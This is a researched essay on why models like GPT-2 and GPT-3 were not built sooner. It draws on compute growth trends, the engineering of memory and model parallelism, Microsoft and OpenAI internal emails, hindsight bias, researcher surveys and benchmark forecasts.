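Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that growth in the training compute of the largest models slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. The analysis left out AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master. Including both lowers the later growth rate to 3.3-fold a year. The date of the slowdown also depends on which models are included.

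Epoch AI suggested that AI was in a compute overhang from 2010 to 2018, meaning that experiments were small compared with the computing power researchers could have used. Once developers saw that neural networks improved with size, they couldquickly scale up training runs on modest groups of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI said it was not confident in this explanation. Sevilla and colleagues list other explanations for the slower growth of large runs, including budget limits, engineering difficulties, the chip shortage of 2020–2022 and large models that companies kept secret.

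If the explanation is right, the fast growth before 2018 is evidence that earlier runs had been too small. Suppose the best size for a run rose only 1.4-fold a year, as chips became faster, while actual runs grew 6.9-fold. The gap would shrink by a factor of 4.9 each year. If runs had reached the best size by 2018, runs in 2010 would have been about 300,000 times too small.

That number greatly overstates anyone's mistake, because researchers in 2010 had much less reason to train large networks. AlexNet's success in 2012 made larger networks worth paying for, as did each later success. Some of the growth therefore came from learning that scale worked, and the compute record doesn't distinguish this growth from growth that people could have justified earlier.

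The explanation also implies that language models still had an overhang when the general overhang was ending. Epoch AI thinks growth became harder at about 10^22 FLOP. The largest language run of 2018 used about a twentieth of that. GPT-2 used about a fifth in February 2019, and Facebook's RoBERTa used almost all of it in July. Developers could have trained language models with about as much compute as RoBERTa a year or more earlier without a new kind of cluster.

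### Growth rates and the right level

A high growth rate shows that spending responded to something, but it doesn't show that spending was high enough. The time needed to reach the right level is

years = log(G) / log(g / h)

where G is the initial shortfall, g is the yearly growth of actual runs and h is the yearly growth of the best size. If runs in 2012 were a million times too small, actual growth was 11.5-fold and the best size rose 1.4-fold a year, closing the gap would take about six and a half years. Runs would have been too small throughout the fastest growth on record. If AlexNet was about the right size for 2012 and every good result then justified a larger run, the record would look the same, and nobody would have underinvested.

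The growth in training compute is evidence against one version of the underfunding claim, that companies with money ignored the benefits of scale for the whole decade. They made their training runs thousands of times larger in vision, translation and games, where they could see results. To explain why they waited to do the same with general language models, we need evidence about what they expected from those models.

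Rapid growth also means a large shortfall in compute can amount to a short delay. When compute grows 6.9-fold a year, a run that is a hundred times too small is less than two and a half years behind. The largest language run of 2018 was an eighteenth the size of the largest vision run, which put it about a year and a half behind.

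## Engineering records and simulations of earlier training

A delay of a year and a half could have had causes other than a lack of money. A company that wanted a much larger language model also needed software to divide the model among hundreds of chips, fast links between the chips, and engineers who could make both work. Most of that software appeared between late 2017 and early 2020. Engineering papers from those years, an internal Microsoft email and two thought experiments about older computers give some idea of how much sooner large models could have been built with more money. GPT-3 could probably have been built about a year sooner.

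### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing the finished one. *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper by Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), counted 16 bytes per parameter for training.

| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The parameter, as a 16-bit number | 2 |
| Its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment | 2 |
| A more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
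| A running average of past gradients | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |

The last two entries belong to Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into adjustments. For GPT-3 the total is

175 × 10^9 × 16 bytes = 2.8 × 10^12 bytes

or 2.8 terabytes. A V100 held at most 32 gigabytes, so this training state alone would fill 88 chips.

The chips must also store intermediate results for the text they are processing. For GPT-2, the training state takes 24 gigabytes, and the intermediate results for 32 passages take about 60 more. Engineers can reduce the space for intermediate results to about 8 gigabytes by discarding most of them and recomputing them later, which adds a third to the computation. The total is then about 32 gigabytes, the memory capacity of a V100. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that ordinary training software ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters.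 GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, was therefore about the largest model that a team could train without dividing it among chips.

Waiting for bigger chips would not have solved the problem. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the largest language models were growing about tenfold a year, while chips took about four years to improve tenfold.

### Dividing a model among chips

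Data parallelism is the simplest way to use many chips. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. The chips then average their gradients and make the same adjustments, so the copies stay identical. This saves time but not memory, because each chip still needs 16 bytes per parameter. The batch size also limits the number of chips. GPT-3's batches of 3.2 million tokens held about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens each, so data parallelism alone could have used at most about 1,560 chips, one per passage.

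Tensor parallelism divides the matrices, or large tables of numbers, inside each layer of the network among chips. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this with little communication. Much of the work in a transformer layer is multiplying by one matrix, applying a simple function to each result and multiplying by a second matrix. Each chip takes some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can do both multiplications by itself, and the chips only have to add up their results at the end. Attention allows a similar division. Each layer needs two of these additions when the model makes its predictions and two more when it computes gradients. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which makes 384 additions for every piece of text.

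The chips must wait for each addition to finish, so they need fast links. On the servers that Rajbhandari and colleagues used, a link carried 300 gigabytes a second between chips in the same server but only 12.5 between servers. When they spread a model with 40 billion parameters over two servers, each V100 ran at about 5 teraFLOP/s, less than 5% of its maximum. Tensor parallelism worked well up to about 20 billion parameters, the most that one server with 16 V100s could handle. GPT-3's training state would have filled six such servers.

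Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, so chips exchange data only where one group ends and the next begins. The drawback is that later chips sit idle until the earlier ones have finished. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, reduced the waiting by cutting each batch into small pieces, so that the first chip can start on the second piece while the second chip works on the first. The share of time that chips spend idle is

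(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

where p is the number of groups and m the number of pieces. With eight groups and an undivided batch, the chips are idle seven-eighths of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 18%. In a test on a transformer, it made eight chips almost five times faster. The method also worked over slow links, where going from two chips to eight made training 3.3 times faster.

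Mixed precision makes each chip faster. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) did most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which recent chips could process two to eight times as fast as 32-bit ones. But very small numbers round to zero in 16 bits. In one speech model, this happened to about 5% of the gradients, and training entirely in 16 bits made the model much less accurate. The researchers fixed this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters, and by multiplying the error by a constant before computing gradients and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Mixed precision halves the memory needed for intermediate results, but because of the extra copy, it still needs 16 bytes per parameter.

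State sharding removes the duplication in data parallelism. In ZeRO, each chip permanently stores only a share of the training state and fetches other parts as needed. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, this can cut the training state on each chip from 120 gigabytes to 1.9, but it increases communication by 50%.

A model of GPT-3's size needs several of these methods at once, and they interfere with each other. OpenAI divided GPT-3 both within and between layers. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed of training, and so double its cost. A good combination kept 3,072 of Nvidia's newer A100 chips at 52% of their maximum speed, compared with the usual estimate of 22% for GPT-3.

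### Tools inside and outside Google

Google could train models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-2 came out. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, November 2018) described a programming language that lets a researcher choose which dimensions of a model to divide among chips. The team used it to train a transformer with 4.9 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-2, on news sentences. The model trained on 512 TPU cores joined by fast direct links, an arrangement Google calls a pod. The run sustained 6 petaFLOP/s for 13 hours, a total of about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly a seventh of what GPT-2 needed.

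At that speed, the cluster could have trained GPT-2 in under four days and GPT-3 in about 20 months. So by late 2018 Google had the software and hardware to make a model like GPT-2, but it would have needed a much larger cluster for one like GPT-3.

The results gave Google mixed evidence on whether to continue. On the news sentences, doubling the model from 2.5 to 4.9 billion parameters hardly helped, probably because there was too little text for so large a model. On a larger collection of text from Wikipedia, the error was still falling as the models grew. Shazeer and colleagues also had their models complete sentences about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They found that the larger models' completions reflected more knowledge of the world, but a model with 1.3 billion parameters still wrongly described him as a transplant surgeon and Harvard astrophysicist.

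Google kept enlarging its training runs. By July 2019, Huang and colleagues had trained a translation model with 6 billion parameters and shown that a transformer with 84 billion would fit in the memory of 128 TPU cores, though they did not fully train the larger model. That October, Google published T5-11B. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it was trained on 1,024 TPU chips.

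Other companies could read about Google's tools but had trouble using them. Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia complained that both GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow forced researchers to rewrite their models and relied on unfinished software. *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) still found few examples of GPipe in use. *torchgpipe* (2020) provided a ready-made version for PyTorch, a popular programming framework, in April of that year, 17 months after Google's GPipe paper.

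Megatron-LM was much easier to adopt because it needed only a few extra operations in PyTorch. Nvidia used it to train an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 V100s, each running at 76% of the speed of a single chip working alone. The published settings imply that the run took about a week, which would cost roughly $130,000 at $1.50 per chip-hour.

| Tool | Developer | First published | What it divides | Largest language or translation model by May 2020 |
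|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh-TensorFlow | Google | November 2018 | Any dimension of the model or batch | 11 billion parameters (T5) |
| GPipe | Google | November 2018 | Groups of layers | 6 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | Matrices within layers | 8.3 billion |
| ZeRO | Microsoft | October 2019 | Training state | 17 billion (Turing-NLG) |

Public tools reached GPT-3's size only in May 2020, the month OpenAI announced it. In that month's version of their paper, Rajbhandari and colleagues combined ZeRO with Megatron-LM to run models of up to 170 billion parameters on 400 V100s. They measured the models' speed but did not train them to completion. At about 15 petaFLOP/s, training GPT-3 on their cluster would have taken eight months. Before May 2020, OpenAI had to develop its own way of dividing the model across GPUs, and it could use a Microsoft cluster with fast links.

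### Microsoft and BERT-Large

A June 2019 email from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and co-founder Bill Gates shows how much trouble a rich company could have with a small model. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google, as Confino (2024) reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*.

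Scott wrote that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of Google's BERT-Large, even though Google had published the design, because "our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started, which gave it a year to put BERT into products and begin larger models. Scott saw the effects in Google's search engine, which had just gained 10 percentage points on a measure of how well search engines answered questions. He had at first dismissed the game-playing projects at Google and OpenAI as stunts, but he changed his mind when both used the infrastructure behind those projects to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

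Microsoft's difficulty must have been getting many chips to work together and having people who knew how, because neither memory nor the price of computing explains the six months. BERT-Large has 340 million parameters, so its training state takes about 5.4 gigabytes and fits easily on one V100. The computing for one training run cost only a few thousand dollars. Later in 2019, Nvidia trained the same model in 67 minutes on 1,024 of its chips.

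Scott's description of the staff supports this. He said Microsoft had very good machine-learning researchers in its search, vision and speech groups, but the core deep-learning teams within those groups were very small and their ambitions had been constrained. Even with more resources, he said, they would still have to learn to work at a larger scale. He put Microsoft "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

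Scott wrote the email to explain why a deal with OpenAI interested him, so he had a reason to make Microsoft's own position look bad. The released copy is also heavily redacted. Nadella replied the same day, copying in the chief financial officer. He said the email explained why he wanted to go ahead, and promised to make the infrastructure staff deliver. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI less than six weeks later.

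Microsoft also caught up faster than Scott expected. Its ZeRO paper appeared four months after his email. In February 2020 the company announced Turing-NLG, which had 50 times as many parameters as BERT-Large and was the largest published language model until GPT-3. Microsoft must already have employed some of the necessary engineers when Scott wrote the email. This suggests that Microsoft partly lacked a decision by management to prioritize large models. Such a decision would have cost little.

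### A GPT-4-sized run in 2012

If engineers had known what they know now, they could have done enormous training runs on older chips. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modeled mathematically how communication slows down large clusters. They estimated that a three-month run on V100s stays efficient up to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, almost 10,000 times GPT-3's total. The links between chips were therefore not a fundamental obstacle to training GPT-3.

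Epoch AI turned this work into a public simulator and tried it on the GTX 580, the gaming card that had trained AlexNet in 2012. It found that those cards could have supported a three-month training run of up to 10^26 FLOP, enough for a model as big as GPT-4, while staying above 80% of their achievable speed. The run would have needed 16 million cards at about $300 each, for a total of around $5 billion, while the chips that trained GPT-4 cost about $400 million. In the simulation, the best way to divide the work was to combine 1,024-way data parallelism, 32-way pipeline parallelism and 512-way tensor parallelism.

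GPT-3 took about a three-hundredth of that compute, so by the same figures it would have needed about 50,000 cards, costing $15 million in total. Servers, networking and electricity would have added a lot, perhaps more than the cards cost, but several companies could have paid the full amount in 2012.

The calculation assumes much later knowledge. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled a network like the transformer, which did not exist until 2017, and used a pipeline scheduling method from 2024. They assumed that chips never fail, and they describe their results as likely upper limits. For the GTX 580, Epoch AI had to guess several properties, including its network delays and how much of its speed software could actually use.

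Finding enough text would also have been a serious problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP trains a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. For GPT-3, OpenAI collected web pages from 41 monthly archives covering 2016 to 2019 and had 410 billion tokens left after filtering. The imagined run would have needed more than 40 times as much.

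By 2018, there was enough text to train a model of GPT-3's size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only about 180 billion of those 410 billion tokens. If the archives were similar in size, those from 2016 and 2017 alone would have been enough.

### GPT-2 in 2005

The pseudonymous blogger dynomight goes back further and asks why nobody built GPT-2 in 2005. The fastest computer in the world was then BlueGene/L, which IBM had built for $290 million at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. By November 2005 it could perform 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second. Taking 10^21 FLOP as a rough figure for GPT-2,

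10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

The 41-day estimate assumes that the machine runs at full speed throughout. With Epoch AI's higher figure of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and the 22% efficiency assumed for GPT-3, the run takes almost a year. Spreading the machine's price over five years gives a cost of $6.5 million for the 41-day run and $57 million for the longer one. In 2019, the same training cost at most about $28,000.

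Many of the methods were also missing. Dynomight lists the transformer, Adam, techniques for stabilizing training and modern ways of dividing text into tokens. One reader doubted that anyone could have gathered GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text in 2005, because OpenAI chose the web pages by following links that Reddit users had upvoted, and Reddit only opened that year. But large amounts of text were available soon afterwards. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), by 2007 researchers had built web-scale versions of an older kind of language model, which counts how often short sequences of words occur.

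Dynomight thinks people could have filled these gaps sooner if they had known what to aim for, so the gaps aren't the real explanation. In the essay's thought experiment, civilisation collapses and later recovers the technology of 2005. All the survivors remember about language models is that 10^21 operations and a huge amount of text are enough to make a useful one. Dynomight believes they would build it earlier than we did. The American moon programme could spend heavily from the start because engineers understood the physics and knew what success would look like. In 2000, nobody knew how to improve language models, what a good one would cost or how good it could become. Progress came in small steps instead, as cheaper computing allowed more experiments, and promising results attracted more people and money.

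This is a good argument against calling the delay a mistake, but it leaves open whether someone should have paid for more experiments. Experiments to find out what to scale would have been very expensive in 2005. Baidu's 2017 scaling study used about 50 years of GPU time. If each GPU sustained 5 teraFLOP/s, the study took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is more than training GPT-2 took. BlueGene/L would have needed most of a year at full speed to repeat it.

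By 2018, such experiments cost little, but they were still necessary. When Shoeybi and colleagues enlarged BERT, it performed worse. Larger versions did better only after they rearranged the steps that keep the numbers inside each layer within a reasonable range. A company that had paid for a giant BERT in 2018 without such experiments might have concluded that larger models didn't perform better.

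### Buying the tools sooner

The obvious objection is that companies pay for infrastructure too. If GPT-3 could not be trained until the software and clusters were ready, perhaps the delay came from underinvestment in them.

The cost of the software supports the objection. The four papers on Mesh-TensorFlow, GPipe, Megatron-LM and ZeRO have 31 different authors. If each had worked on nothing else for a year, at the $330,000 assumed earlier for OpenAI's staff, the total would be about $10 million. That is close to the estimate for the whole GPT-3 project, and it would cover four overlapping tools when one company needed only one or two. The tools also didn't depend on a recent scientific discovery. Shazeer and colleagues trace the idea of dividing a model among chips to work at Google from 2012.

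The $10 million leaves out the underlying programming frameworks, chip design and failed projects. More importantly, extra money shortens some delays much more than others. Google needed 17 months to get from the transformer to Mesh-TensorFlow, although it had plenty of money and had invented both. Nvidia, which had a model to copy, published Megatron-LM seven months after GPT-2. A large cluster also takes time to design, build and test, which Sevilla and colleagues suspect was one factor that held back the largest training runs.

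Engineers with the right experience were also scarce. A participant in the October 2020 workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* compared models like GPT-3 to experiments at particle accelerators, which need many kinds of specialist. One company can hire such people from another by paying more, but higher pay takes several years to increase their number. People mostly learn to train large models by training slightly smaller ones, which limits how many steps a company can skip. Mistakes also become harder to correct as training runs grow. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, but they could not afford to retrain the model.

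Waiting also had an advantage. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) observed that work that needs a cluster one year can often run on a consumer machine the next, because people find methods that need much less compute once they know something is possible. A company that paid to develop its own tools in 2018 could have downloaded better ones for free two years later.

From these lead times, we can roughly estimate how much sooner a well-funded team could have trained each model. By the end of 2017, the transformer, the V100 and mixed precision were all available, and a model of GPT-2's size needed little else. A well-funded team could have trained one during 2018, up to a year before OpenAI released GPT-2. A company that started working towards GPT-3 as soon as the transformer appeared might have had the software by late 2018, as Google did. It would then have needed some practice with models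 of intermediate size and a cluster several times larger than the one Google used for Mesh-TensorFlow, so 2019 is a plausible date for GPT-3. Before 2018, even a very large budget would probably have produced a worse model at a much higher price.

The case for underinvestment in infrastructure is therefore strongest for companies like Microsoft, which had money and capable engineers but kept the relevant teams small. It is weaker for Google, which had paid for the tools and hardware by late 2018. Google's managers could have ordered a larger general-purpose language model then, and the reason they didn't is not in the engineering records.

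## Surveys, forecasts and internal documents from the time

Whether anyone made a mistake before 2020 depends on what returns they could have expected. Surveys, paid forecasts and private emails from the time record some of those expectations. Most researchers and forecasters underestimated language models. A small group at OpenAI expected enormous gains from computing power, but until 2018 it mainly wanted to use that power for games and robots.

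### Hindsight bias

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's sense of how likely it was. Participants read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the background and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. The other groups also read that a particular outcome had happened, then estimated the same probabilities from the background. The first group gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while people who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The least expected outcome was a stalemate followed by a peace settlement, which the first group gave 12% and people who had read that it happened gave 27%.

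In a further experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they had never learned the outcome, but this did not help much, and their estimates of its likelihood were still too high. They also rated facts that fitted the outcome as more important. In a related study that year, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

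An error of this size could reverse the conclusion about GPT-3. Under the earlier assumptions, a company needed a 9% chance of success to justify the whole project. Someone who would have said 5% in 2019 might now say 10% and conclude that the companies blundered. Hindsight also distorts how people judge the facts. It now seems obvious that people should have noticed the scaling laws, and it is easy to forget Baidu's discouraging results for language.

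People ask why nobody spent more on language models because language models succeeded, and few ask the same about ideas that looked as promising in 2018 but failed. This selection would be a problem even if everyone had a perfect memory. Documents from the time can correct faulty memories, but they don't fully solve the selection problem, because people mostly preserve and publish the documents of those who succeeded.

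### Sceptics and the reception of GPT-3

Sceptics made several arguments between 2018 and 2020. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and its poor performance on problems unlike its training examples. Two years later he showed that GPT-2 wrote fluently but often failed at simple reasoning, and he suggested investing in other approaches. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can keep up small talk but can't help when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks.

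Marcus's argument is directly relevant to investment, and GPT-3 weakened it within months by doing many things that GPT-2 could not. Bender and Koller's argument is about meaning. It would not have helped a company much in estimating profits, because people will pay for a program that drafts letters whether or not it understands what it writes.

Even people who followed scaling closely had doubts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern became one of the best-known advocates of larger models, but in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) he admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him. After seeing Meena, T5, Turing-NLG and similar models, he had thought the returns from scaling were starting to shrink. He had also found the theory behind pretraining unconvincing, because a model might need more text than exists to learn to reason, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

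In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalled that many people first scoffed at GPT-3 as a waste, since it was a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but made only moderate gains on benchmarks. He cited a blog post that called the GPT-3 paper disappointing. Half a year later the paper had won a best-paper award and, by his account, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. Fischhoff's results would lead us to expect such claims, but Gwern was not a neutral witness and did not count opinions.

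### Language researchers in 2022

A better measure of opinion is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and six months before ChatGPT, respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents had estimated on average that 47% would, the largest such error in the survey.

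The statement is extreme, so respondents could reject it and still expect a model ten times larger to be very profitable. 57% of them thought that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. A question about whether the field focused too much on scaling up models was closer to a judgement about budgets. Over 72% said it did, and respondents underestimated this majority too, guessing 58%.

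A manager who asked researchers for advice in 2022 would therefore probably have heard that there was already too much scaling. But the respondents may not have had profits in mind. About 73% worked in universities, which could rarely afford the largest models, and those who objected to the focus on scale also tended to think that private companies had too much influence. The 327 respondents made up about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented. The survey also came too late to measure opinion before 2020, though researchers were probably not much keener on scale before they saw GPT-3.

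### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasters with money at stake also underestimated progress after GPT-3 on three of four tests. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on these tests at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) compares the first predictions with the results. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the start was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests. Progress on recognising actions in video was also faster than they expected, but progress on resisting deliberately misleading images was slower.

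The miss on MATH looks worse than it was because Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June, the day used to settle the forecasts. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The MMLU result is less sensitive to timing. A separate group of forecasters, whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500, also did badly on MATH, giving only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026.

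Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had found the contest's 2025 forecast of just over 50% surprisingly high, and his students considered him more optimistic about progress than most of the field. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for any model.

These errors can support either side of the argument. If paid forecasters underestimated progress in 2021, when GPT-3 and the scaling laws were already public, an investor who did so in 2018 was making an ordinary error. But the errors were consistently in one direction, which suggests that forecasters were misreading evidence they already had. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an Open Philanthropy analysis.

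The error was fairly easy to reduce. In July 2022 Steinhardt wrote down forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was close on both. AI experts in another tournament also seemed to do better than general forecasters with strong records. Steinhardt had thought poorly of experts because of casual conversations, but he now thought they did much better when they had to write down numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that by 2025 median forecasts on several tests were close to the results.

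In 2018, a company could have asked its researchers for numerical forecasts at almost no cost. Those forecasts might still have been poor, because the experts of 2022 had just seen everyone guess too low.

### People who expected scale to work

The best-known public statement of the opposite view is "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. He argued that researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, and that these programs kept losing to general methods that could use more computation. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The argument gave investors a reason to favour simple methods that improve with more hardware. But Sutton didn't single out text prediction, or say how large a model should be or when such a model would be profitable.

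Gwern's essay was more specific about language, but he wrote it after GPT-3, so it supports the case for spending in late 2020 and is little evidence about 2018. He wrote that he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear in a model of its size. He also overstated the progress when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, because he had used base-2 logarithms for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3. In the same units, the drop is about 25%.

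Dario Amodei has a better claim to foresight. By his own later account, he argued in a 2017 internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever techniques mattered less than a few things, including the amount of computation, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and a goal that works at any scale. He has said that the document was not specifically about language models. The earliest public record of his thinking is *AI and Compute*, from May 2018. He then helped lead the work on GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3, so he acted on the belief before the results were known.

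### The OpenAI founders' emails

Lawsuits have made public many emails between OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued it in 2024 over its move away from non-profit status. Lawyers made their closing arguments to a jury in May 2026 (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Both sides chose documents that helped their case, so the collection is not a fair sample, but the founders wrote the emails before they knew how things would turn out.

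Their views on computing power changed quickly. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that huge clusters of chips played "a less important role". By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. In July he wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. He asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

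Sutskever requested about enough computing power to train GPT-3. At 5 teraFLOP/s each, the speed assumed earlier for Baidu's GPUs, 5,000 GPUs could have done as much arithmetic as GPT-3's training in about five months. The projects he described were the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand, not a language model. He expected AGI to come from programs competing against each other in simulated worlds. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, was still calling such competition OpenAI's "credible path".

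The same emails contain forecasts that can be checked.

| Forecast by Sutskever, June–July 2017 | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Master one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | OpenAI's program beat top players in August 2017 |
| Completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | Still unsolved years later |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube or does a similar trick | December 2017 | OpenAI showed the cube in October 2019 |
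| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Nobody came close by then |
| AI proves a long-standing conjecture and consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Both came years later |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Debatable by then, clear with ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Hardware ten times faster each year | 2021 or 2022 | Nvidia's main AI chip became about 2.5 times faster from 2017 to 2020 |

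Sutskever was usually right about the direction of progress, but the dates he predicted were far too early. An investor who relied on his timetable would have lost patience or run out of money before most of the returns arrived.

Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, came closest to stating the scaling hypothesis. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the court documents, includes a January 2018 email in which he wrote that computing power was necessary and "possibly even sufficient" for AGI, and that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. He proposed paying for the computing power by attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he thought could sell a lot of cars once it had full self-driving in two or three years. Tesla did not achieve full self-driving in that time. Musk agreed with the plan, and in December 2018 he told OpenAI that it needed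 "billions per year immediately or forget it" and had no chance of mattering otherwise. OpenAI released GPT-2 less than two months later, and the whole GPT-3 project probably cost less than $50 million.

The emails therefore weaken the idea that a lack of money held back language models. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). That was far short of the pledges but several times the likely cost of GPT-3. In January 2018 Brockman reported a "very large appetite" among potential investors. That December, Sam Altman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively. In the same email he described Dota and robot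 hands first, then wrote that language was progressing fast. He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue program the next year. The people who believed most strongly in scale had money, and until 2018 they ran most of their large experiments on problems other than language.

### Microsoft's refusal and its change of mind

Microsoft's internal emails show that it turned down a request from OpenAI for much more computing than it had previously promised. In 2016 Microsoft had promised OpenAI $50 million of computing over three years. In August 2017 Altman asked for "probably something like $300 million" at list prices for the Dota project, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Microsoft's managers calculated that the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue. One of them, Jason Zander, saw publicity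 value for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but refused to "take a complete bath".

Microsoft's managers had doubts about more than cost. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and had seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable GPUs. GeekWire found these emails among more than 200 documents, most of them from Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI was asking for help with a video game, so the emails do not show that Microsoft misjudged language models, and the managers' arithmetic on that proposal seems sound.

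Microsoft executives explained the company's $1 billion investment in OpenAI differently in 2019 than in later testimony. Scott's email from June 2019 stressed Google's lead in training large models. In July Amy Hood, the finance chief, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, most of Microsoft's gain would come from selling it computing. Years later, Nadella testified that he and Scott had judged transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. The 2019 emails are better evidence of what persuaded Microsoft, because Nadella knew about ChatGPT by the time he testified. He may well have thought this about language models in 2019, though, and Scott had been impressed by them. Nadella also testified that Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI rather than invest in OpenAI.

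### Did Google and DeepMind disbelieve in scaling?

Gwern argued that OpenAI built GPT-3 first because its richer rivals did not believe in scaling. He thought Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, was too focused on practical, short-term work, while DeepMind held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, in which it would invent the parts of a brain-like system one by one and enlarge each when it was ready. He wrote that rivals had the money and the chips but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

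Gwern is right, at least, that neither Google nor DeepMind lacked resources. DeepMind's behaviour also fits his description, since it used enormous amounts of computation once a method had worked in a game.

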